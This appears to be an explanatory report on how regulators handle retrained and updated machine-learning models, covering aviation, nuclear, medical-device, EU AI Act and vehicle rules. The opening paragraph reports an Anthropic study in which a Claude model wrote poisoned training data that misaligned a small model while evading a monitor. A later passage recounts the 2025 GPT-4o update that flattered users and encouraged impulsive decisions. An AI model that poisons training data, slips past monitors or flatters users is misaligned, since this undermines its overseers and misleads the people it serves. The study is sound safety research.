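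Many developers screen training data before using it, which is the nearest equivalent to reading through a proposed change. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how far screening can be trusted, run by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They had a Claude model write data intended to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor much like the company's own, and it succeeded given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. An honest developer's data is much less likely to slip through in this way. Still, a clean screening result is weak evidence that a retrained model will behave like the old one.

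### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure of this kind reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

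According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made such updates by testing many small adjustments to the training process separately, combining them into one model and evaluating that model before launch. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

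The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was fast because OpenAI still had an earlier version intact.

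The Nimrod's engineers had also approved changes one at a time, but nobody had properly examined the result as a whole. OpenAI did test the combined changes, but its tests did not cover sycophancy, which its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged. Tracing each requirement to a test, as DO-178C requires for aircraft software, would have exposed the missing test without anyone having to understand the model's weights.

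OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user figures looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be slight. The company concluded that no launch is "small". This is a sensible lesson, but a company that takes it seriously gives up much of the benefit of grading changes, which is to save the most thorough reviews for the few that need them.

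### When retraining changes little

Some retraining does leave a model's other abilities largely intact. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns from whether its own answers succeed. The researchers taught a small language model mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks. Both methods taught the new skill, but reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened them.

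Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more the further their answers on the new task moved from the original model's. They measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum, over all possible answers *y* to a question, of *p*(*y*) × ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)), where *p* is the old model's probability for an answer and *q* is the new model's. If the old model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04. If the new probability is 0.5, it is about 0.37. The average divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in the language models. Models forget less with reinforcement learning because it works from answers they already give, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. When trained on supervised answers chosen to minimize the divergence, the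 small network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

Divergence on the new task is the most promising basis for grading a retraining by size, because developers can measure it without testing everything the model used to do. It is not yet good enough for a safety case. Sheng and Lu cite another group that found the measure to be of limited and inconsistent value. Shenfeld and colleagues also tracked average scores, which can hide negative flips. They mostly tested abilities, whereas the problem with the GPT-4o update, which followed reinforcement learning, was how the model behaved towards its users.

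Retraining can also improve many behaviours at once. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found retraining methods that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure in a model, including deception and sycophancy, while preserving its measured capabilities. The company acknowledged that other important capabilities may have degraded unnoticed, and that it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

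A system's architecture can sometimes limit the effects of a change, but locking most of the weights is not enough by itself. When Ricci and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the flip rate was still 7.08% before they applied their remedy. Developers can do better if they plan before training which parts of the model to keep separate. Anthropic's researchers describe a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a language model's weights, so that developers can easily remove it later.

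It would be simpler for the runway makers to leave version 1 alone, train a second network only for snow, and use the airport's official runway report to choose between them. On a dry runway, the aircraft would then run the same network the regulator approved, and the old evidence would still apply. The makers would need new evidence for the snow network and for the switch between the two, including what happens on a half-cleared runway. Sculley and colleagues recommend separate models where a problem divides naturally, as this one does. A chatbot's work has few such boundaries, since a user can move from a programming question to a failing marriage in the same conversation.

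## What do aviation and nuclear regulators now ask of machine learning?

Regulators have mostly avoided the problem of retrained models by approving only models that have stopped changing. The developer freezes the weights after training and collects evidence about that version. If the developer later trains a better version, it must collect new evidence. Aviation authorities have worked out this approach in the most detail. A study for Britain's nuclear regulator, finished in March 2026, reaches much the same conclusion.

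### Learned and learning AI

The first version of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains why the agency separates "learned" from "learning" AI. The designer of a learned model controls it directly and can test it before anyone flies with it. Once the FAA has accepted the model, the manufacturer monitors it in service along with the rest of the aircraft. A learning model would have a new version after every adjustment, and nobody could qualify every version. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the fleet would soon contain 500 different models.

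The manufacturer of a learning system would have to show that the learning process always leaves the system safe, even when a model learns something false or something that is true at only one airport. The FAA considers this a research topic and thinks learning systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification.

A manufacturer can still improve a learned model by recording data in service, training the model further on the ground and sending out an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The time this takes limits how often the manufacturer can update. The FAA wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional" ways of checking a revision, which would ease this limit a lot, but it was still developing the methods in 2024.

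Some problems with testing a neural network remain after it is frozen. Testers of critical aviation software measure how much of the program their tests have run, to find gaps such as an emergency routine that no test has reached. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single image can therefore produce 100% coverage without showing whether the network will handle the next image correctly. To compensate, the FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the network, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

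The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require equipment to do its job and fail safely no matter how the designer built it. But it lacks an agreed way to show that a neural network meets those regulations.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The FAA decided to develop those methods through real projects, starting with functions that could do little harm. It uses issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle something new in a project. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, took a small neural network through this process. The network suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots, a job that previously needed a computationally heavy algorithm.

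Autonomy Global reported that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a 2025 conference panel that the company chose the function to test the certification path. The function is at Level D, the lowest level at which software has any effect on safety, because the pilots decide whether to follow its advice.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, report that Collins submitted a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. It also described where the training data came from, how Collins prepared the data and trained the network, and how well the network performed in tests. The FAA and Collins then agreed which evidence would show compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The work took more than a year. The FAA made no concession for the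 network being only a small part of a larger piece of software.

The precedent is useful, but it is probably an easy case. An ordinary algorithm can already calculate a good cruising altitude, so engineers can presumably check the network's answers against it for as many flight conditions as they like. The makers of the runway network have no formula for recognising a deer, so they depend on people to label images, and they can never collect every image that matters.

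Collins's network does not learn in flight. Ford said that a model is "frozen" once it has been trained and verified, and that it then always gives the same output for the same input.

If Collins retrained the network for an aircraft with different engines, the new version would presumably need its own safety assurance under the FAA's general rule, since Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no separate route for retrained versions. The issue paper should make the second approval faster, because the two sides have already agreed what kinds of evidence count. But Collins would still have to produce that evidence again, since the old test results apply only to the old weights. This may take little work for a Level D advisory system whose correct output is known.

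Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the same panel that regulators and industry still had to define how to update models periodically without full recertification. He called safe updating "the next big question". Joby uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS, so it has more to gain from updates than the maker of a cruise-level adviser.

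Merlin, a company building an automated pilot, said in August 2026 that it had closed an issue paper on the machine learning that lets its system talk to air traffic controllers, according to AIN's *Merlin clears certification hurdle AI cockpit* (2026). Merlin is seeking certification in New Zealand, whose aviation authority is working with the FAA, and is using a Cessna Caravan as its test aircraft. Closing the issue paper settled a question within the programme but did not certify the aircraft. Tests of this system cannot be nearly as complete as those for cruising altitudes, because controllers can phrase an instruction in many ways, in many accents and over a bad radio link.

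### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Each issue paper applies to only one project, and manufacturers would prefer a common standard like DO-178C. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The standard is still a draft. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The committee had previously aimed for June 2026. SAE's first ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. A companion document with worked examples is due by the end of June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without it.

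In August 2025 the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee presented the seventh draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the FAA. The first issue would cover only models that developers train by supervised learning, using examples labelled with the right answers, and that do not adapt in use. A second issue would add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

The draft also excludes any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Developers first assess the hazards of the function, and they cannot use the standard if its software would have to be above Level C. The makers of the runway network could use it only if they showed that a missed obstacle or a false alarm would be no worse than a major failure, perhaps because the pilots still watch the runway themselves. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and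 B.

Below the ceiling, the committee treats a deployed model as software. A model must be correct to qualify, but it can still have open problem reports, which are records of known faults that the developers have not corrected. The runway network could therefore enter service with a recorded weakness in handling white plastic sheeting, provided the safety assessment showed that the consequences were acceptable.

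Here, though, "correct" allows for some errors. A network that must detect at least 99% of obstacles can miss an obstacle and still meet its requirement, whereas ordinary software has a fault if it gives even one wrong answer in 10,000. The committee says that safety in machine learning amounts to performing at set thresholds and accepting some error. The thresholds therefore have to be right, because a reviewer has no line of code to check instead.

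Under the standard, developers would treat the model and the code that prepares its data as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. For the runway network, the unit would include the code that crops and brightens the images. Existing aviation standards would still govern the larger system around the unit and the software and hardware that implement it.

Both regulators helped with the draft but have reservations. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model behaves. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. Such properties include the expected error, the effect of a small change in the input, and how fully the data covers the possible inputs.

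The FAA's objection matters for retraining because, if approval depended mainly on the development process, a developer could argue that a second model from the same process needed little new evidence. Version 2 of the runway network made 200 new errors even though it came from much the same process as version 1, so the FAA seems right to want measurements of each finished model.

### EASA's guidance

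EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020, before it had applications to judge, and has since issued a series of concept papers on what it expects from applicants. Until it has binding rules, it applies this guidance to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none at Level A or B.

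EASA also sorts AI by how it shares work with people. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA described levels from 0 to 3.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
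| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Braking for an obstacle while the pilot can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Landing with no pilot |

EASA looks at the software assurance level as well as the AI level, because the AI level does not determine how dangerous a failure is. A Level 1 system only helps the pilot, but bad help at the wrong moment could still cause an accident.

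To control changes, EASA separates training a model from running the finished model, which is called inference. Training takes place offline, often on powerful computers that could not be installed on an aircraft. EASA expects the trained model that goes on the aircraft to be static and under configuration control. The developer must also keep records that trace each version from the raw data, through preparation and training, to the file on the aircraft. With those records, an investigator could establish exactly which images and settings produced version 1 of the runway network, even if nobody could explain what a particular weight does.

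The model installed on an aircraft may differ from the one that was trained. Suppose the training computer stores a weight as 0.4273, but the aircraft's processor can represent only 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. The processor would round the weight to about 0.4252. Across millions of weights, this rounding could lower an obstacle's score from 0.302 to 0.298, below the alarm threshold of 0.3. EASA therefore requires developers to document any such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model.

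EASA applies the same caution to later hardware changes. If the makers replace the processor, even without changing any weights, they must carry out an impact analysis to find out which assurance objectives they have to meet again. This analysis is much easier than one for retraining, because the makers can run the old test images through both processors and compare the outputs.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, and opened it for three months of comments, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that follow the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2, supervised learning, and unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for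 patterns in unlabeled data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this framework to the regulations for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

EASA's guidance already goes further than the proposal. Its second concept paper, from March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. The agency has since released a proposed third issue for comment, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules). This widens the range of models a developer might submit, but it need not weaken the freeze, because a developer can train a model by reinforcement learning and still fix its weights before anyone uses it.

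### The study for Britain's nuclear regulator

ONR commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a safety consultancy that belongs to NCC Group. The final version is dated 4 March 2026 and does not name its individual authors. It is advice to ONR, so operators do not have to follow it, but it deals with change control more directly than the aviation documents do.

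Adelard thinks configuration control for AI need not differ much from ordinary configuration control. The operator should control everything that could affect the final system's behaviour, including the training data, test data, algorithm, training process and trained model. Keeping these records is manageable, but it is difficult to work out what else is affected when somebody changes one of the items.

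Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how a change will affect any but the simplest AI models, so engineers cannot tell which tests to repeat. Almost any change to the data, algorithm or training process, even reordering the training data, is therefore likely to require revalidating the model completely. If the new tests reveal new kinds of error, the operator may have to repeat the hazard analysis too.

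A change elsewhere in the plant can have the same effect. Suppose a network looks for cracks in photographs of pipes, and the operator installs brighter lamps. The network is unchanged, but the old photographs may no longer represent the ones the network now receives. If the operator cannot show that the old data is still suitable, it has to update the network, which again requires complete revalidation. Adelard advises operators to ask at the outset whether they could afford to maintain the safety case, and thinks the answer may be "yes" only for systems that will rarely change.

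Adelard is more pessimistic about adaptive models. The operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Adelard would limit such models to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the model might do in future. A model that adapts the order of engineers' routine reports might qualify, as long as the engineers still read all of them in time.

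Adelard doubts that testing even a frozen model can produce the confidence a nuclear safety system normally needs. It expects the safety case to depend mainly on the other parts of the system, which must either tolerate the model's errors or detect them and recover. This could also make retraining less disruptive. Suppose a network adjusts the flow through a cooling pipe, and a separate device with no AI keeps the flow within safe limits. The safety case then depends mostly on the device, which stays the same when the operator retrains the network. The operator would still have to retest the network, but an unexpected error would be much less likely to cause an accident.

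In May, ONR (2026) published the findings of a seven-month "sandbox" in which regulators and industry explored how to assure AI for computer vision and data classification. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods on systems with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy. The FAA takes the same approach in preferring low-risk projects.

### The cost of freezing

Freezing a model also keeps its errors in place. If pilots report that version 1 of the runway network misses obstacles on snow, every aircraft using it will fly with the known fault until the makers have retrained the network, tested it again and obtained approval.

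If service resembled the harder test, there would be 100 misses that version 2 would have avoided for every 10,000 obstacles encountered during the wait. But releasing version 2 immediately would put its 200 new errors into service before anyone had studied them. Waiting a few weeks to examine those errors is easy to justify, but a three-year delay is much harder to justify, particularly if the examination finds nothing alarming.

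The other drawback of a freeze is that the model does not adapt as the world changes. Adelard explains that training usually makes a model best at whatever is most common in its data, so its performance depends on how often each kind of input occurs. A safety case has to specify these frequencies as well as the limits of the operating environment.

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 images in the original test showed obstacles on snow. Version 1 detected 368 of these, or 92%, and 9,552 of the other 9,600, or 99.5%. Its overall detection rate was 99.2%, which met the 99% requirement. The airline then opens routes to northern airports, and 20% of the obstacles its aircraft encounter are now on snow. The expected detection rate falls to 98%, although the network's weights haven't changed and the test included both kinds of image. The network fails the requirement once more than about 7% of obstacles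 are on snow.

Drift can be hard to notice because an alarm that fails to sound leaves no obvious trace unless somebody sees the obstacle and reports it. Adelard warns that people may keep trusting a system because it used to work well. In its guidance, EASA asks for recorded data that lets the applicant monitor safety in service, and the FAA expects manufacturers to watch for changes in operating conditions as they do for other equipment. Both measures would help the makers of the runway alarm only if somebody regularly compared the recordings with what was on the runway.

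Developers can prepare for drift before the freeze by training on a wider range of conditions. Adelard notes that this may make the model somewhat less accurate at first, but more likely to stay accurate. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a model that will remain unchanged for ten years. Developers can also reduce the harm from drift without retraining, for instance by telling pilots not to rely on the alarm when there is snow on the runway. Such a restriction makes the safety case valid again, although the network then does less than its buyers hoped.

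For now, slow corrections do fairly little harm because regulators limit how critical a machine learning function can be. If the cruise-level adviser becomes outdated, the likely result is some wasted fuel. As regulators allow machine learning in functions that prevent accidents, slow corrections and mistakes in hurried updates will both do more harm.

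## Can changes to an AI system be approved in advance?

When a regulator approves only finished versions, every correction has to wait for a new review. To shorten the wait, some regulators approve a range of later changes along with the first version, and set the tests that each change must pass. The developer can then retrain the model and release it without applying again, provided the change is within the range and the model passes the tests.

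Nuclear operators in the United States have worked in a similar way for decades. Under 10 CFR 50.59, they can make changes that pass a test of eight standard questions. Those questions would be hard to answer for a retrained network, so the newer plans rely on testing it instead.

### The US plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the agency suggested an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer can make a change without a new application if it follows a plan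 the FDA has already authorised.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It is not binding, although the statute is. It keeps the three parts described in FDA's 2024 edition:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same update.
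2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the acceptance limits beforehand and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do together.

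If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and keep the version off the market.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care that detects when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting nearly as many real emergencies as the original, within a stated margin. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight to hospitals. In a variation, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would have to apply before advertising this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

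Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. They must generally also keep to the patients and conditions for which the FDA authorised the device, because the agency finds it difficult to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for others. For example, the manufacturer of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could use a plan to add support for new smartphones with suitable cameras, but not to start selling the software to patients.

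Advance approval covers how a change is made as well as the change itself. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct from the one in its plan. It must apply again, even though the plan listed the retraining. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize it.

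The FDA will consider plans for adaptive models that update themselves and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries on what such a model may change. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, says that in practice manufacturers generally lock their models once they are on the market.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices they identified as authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025. They called this a possible missed opportunity, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, but could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

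Other researchers have reached different totals. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, while Carvalho et al. (2025) found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of that year. Poor records may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices conflicted for 9 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans. In all the counts, only a small minority of devices had plans.

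The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. Use of these plans is growing; 22 of the 34 devices received clearance in 2025.

One published update shows how a plan works in practice. Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If those details are missing, it uses version 1 instead.

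*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested versions 1 and 2 of the system on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 patients with the disease, version 1 detected 34 and version 2 detected 37. Of the 217 without it, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. The versions disagreed about 10 patients, so version 2 must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones, a negative flip rate of 0.7%. This is about a third of the runway network's rate, and keeping version 1 inside version 2 probably helped.

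The acceptance limit was much looser than the result. IMVARIA had to show that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, both at detecting the disease and at clearing patients without it. Version 1 detected only 41% of cases, so a 10-point drop would have meant detecting nearly a quarter fewer of them. The company based the limit on the statistical uncertainty in version 1's own results. By that logic, a smaller original study would have justified an even looser limit. The plan still kept the minimum scores that version 1 had to meet, 30% for detection and 80% for clearing.

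IMVARIA also reused the patients from the study that supported version 1's authorisation. This makes the comparison fair, but if the company keeps using the same 300 patients, its developers may gradually favour designs that happen to work well on those patients.

### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems a similar option. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Before doing so, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. Under the Act, a change after market entry is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

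*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the provider had not planned for it. Providers describe planned changes in the system's technical documentation. If another company substantially modifies the system, that company becomes the provider and takes over the duties. These rules were postponed and now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

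*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider might write a full set of tests and limits, or only that it will retrain the model every quarter. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

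The missing detail matters because the Act lets many providers, such as those of software that ranks job applicants, carry out their own conformity assessments. Such a provider could write a vague plan and approve it itself. Medical devices usually need an outside assessor, and a proposed reform of the EU's device rules would add change control plans for them too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of repeated assessments now often leads manufacturers to sell static models.

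### The one-third test for general-purpose models

A different rule applies to general-purpose models, which many companies fine-tune for their own products. A company that does this becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances".

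If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification. The original developer never crosses the threshold, because its later training counts as part of the same model's life, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

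One-third is a very high threshold. The number of operations in training is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of words on which the model trains), so for a given model the test mostly compares amounts of text. If a developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the original amount.

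Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions unrelated to its new training. A change of that size would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in the one-third test. The test is a reasonable way to spare thousands of small companies from documenting somebody else's model, but it is a poor measure of whether a modified model is still safe.

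### Vehicles that change by software update

Carmakers have even more practice with frequent updates, since they can send new software to cars they have already sold. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs these updates in countries that apply it, including Japan and European Union members.

An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must know which software each vehicle has, which other systems an update affects, and whether the update alters anything covered by the vehicle's original approval. If it does, the manufacturer must have the authority extend the approval before release. Otherwise, the manufacturer can record its reasoning and send the update. If a wireless update fails partway through, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or enter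 a safe state.

The authority approves the manufacturer's process for handling updates, but not any particular future change. Compared with an FDA plan, this gives the manufacturer less freedom over important changes and more over minor ones, because the manufacturer decides which updates are minor.

A UN working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to a vote scheduled for that June. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case, have their safety management audited, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so this one could not apply before early 2027.

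The United States does not apply the UN rules. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong. Manufacturers that find a safety defect must report it and offer a remedy, which the law calls a recall. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, a recall usually means updating the whole fleet's software remotely.

Faults can't always be fixed quickly. In November 2026, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. Until a fix exists, a company can only restrict what its vehicles do or leave them running with a known fault. Earlier that month, Waymo had restricted its vehicles because of a different problem, suspending driverless freeway rides nationwide after several cars drove into a construction closure.

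The first fix for a problem may not work. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterwards, and Waymo then issued a recall. Under a plan like the FDA's, the company would have had to agree beforehand on a test that such an update must pass. The update could still have failed on the road if the test did not resemble Austin's streets, but regulators would have had a chance to notice that difference before the update was released.

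### A plan for the runway network

Suppose an aviation regulator accepted change control plans, and the makers of the runway network submitted a short one with version 1:

- **Permitted change.** The makers may fine-tune the network on new images taken by day and in clear weather. The camera, code, network architecture, alarm threshold and 99% requirement stay the same.
- **Acceptance limit.** On 10,000 test images that the developers have never seen, a new version may miss at most 50 obstacles that version 1 detects.
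- **Trigger for full review.** Airport staff log the obstacles they find on runways. If the network in service has missed 18 or more of the latest 1,000, the makers stop releasing updates and the regulator reviews the whole safety case.

Version 2 is a permitted change, but its 200 new errors put it over the acceptance limit. If many of those errors involve white objects on dry tarmac, the makers could add images of plastic sheeting, retrain the network as version 3, and test it on fresh images. If version 3 made only 40 new errors and met the 99% requirement, they could release it without waiting for the regulator. They would need a new approval to make the network work at night.

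The acceptance limit has the drawback of keeping version 2 off aircraft even though that version also corrected 300 old errors. A regulator might reasonably choose a looser limit, or allow more flips if the makers have examined each one.

The trigger is set at 18 misses to allow for chance. A network that misses exactly 1% of obstacles, and so just meets the requirement, would average 10 misses per 1,000 but would exceed 10 in about 40% of batches. With a trigger of 18, it would cause a needless review less than 2% of the time. A network that misses 2% would set off the trigger in any one batch about 70% of the time, and would probably be caught within two batches.

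### Where should a trigger be set?

Published triggers do not always come with a derivation like this. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose triggers for a static model that recognises military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. They would recertify the model if its accuracy fell below a set level, its operating conditions changed substantially, its makers altered how it handles uncertain cases, or the data distribution or the model's architecture changed by more than 30%.

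They do not explain why they chose 30% or how to measure a 30% change in an architecture. To evaluate their approach, they added random noise to the test images. The model's predictions shifted by less than 30%, so they concluded that the model did not need recertification. They did not test whether the system becomes unsafe at a shift of about 30%.

For the runway network, a 30% threshold would be far too loose. The airline's northern routes raised the share of obstacles on snow by only 16 percentage points, which would not trigger recertification, but version 1 then missed twice as many obstacles as its requirement allows. The same threshold could also be too strict. If 40% of the images came to show slightly darker tarmac, the makers would have to recertify the network even if the change made no difference to detection.

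The makers could calculate a better threshold from the safety claim. Version 1 detects 99.5% of obstacles off snow, half a point above the 99% requirement, but 7.5 points fewer on snow. It therefore meets the requirement only while the share of obstacles on snow is below 0.5/7.5, or about 7%. The makers should act when the share reaches that level, however small the shift looks in the data as a whole.

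*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) also ties its triggers to particular claims in the safety case. It gives the example of a system for detecting people, which might violate its safety case if it misses someone in five successive frames. Five is only an illustration, but engineers could justify such a number. If an aircraft lands at 70 metres per second and its camera takes ten frames per second, five missed frames use up 35 metres of warning distance, and the makers can work out whether the aircraft has that much to spare.

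A monitor like this needs a way to detect that the network has missed an obstacle, such as a second sensor or a later frame in which the obstacle appears. A general measure of data shift is easier to collect because it doesn't require the right answers. It can serve as an early warning, and a crude threshold does less harm in a Level D system, where failures have minor effects. But it is not good evidence that everything below the threshold is safe.

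### Objections to approving changes in advance

Critics worry that a model could get steadily worse through updates that each pass their tests. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of emergencies, and its plan lets each new version score up to two points lower than the previous one. Five updates could bring it down to 85%. The FDA's answer is to also compare each version with the original, which would stop the decline at 93%. The law also requires that when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan.

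The reference version changes with each new clearance, which is much less often than if it changed with every update. If the manufacturer later applies for some other change, the FDA does not intend to review again the changes already made under the plan. Once it clears the modified device, other manufacturers can use that version for comparison. Comparison with the original seems a good way to guard against gradual decline, as long as the original test still resembles the patients the device is used on.

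A second complaint is that the company wanting to release the update also writes the limits. The FDA reviews those limits and can refuse a plan while still authorising the device. Outsiders can see only the public documents, which included all four recommended elements for only 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues studied. The public summaries of the radiology plans contained no drift thresholds for retraining. The confidential versions may contain them, but hospitals buying the devices cannot check.

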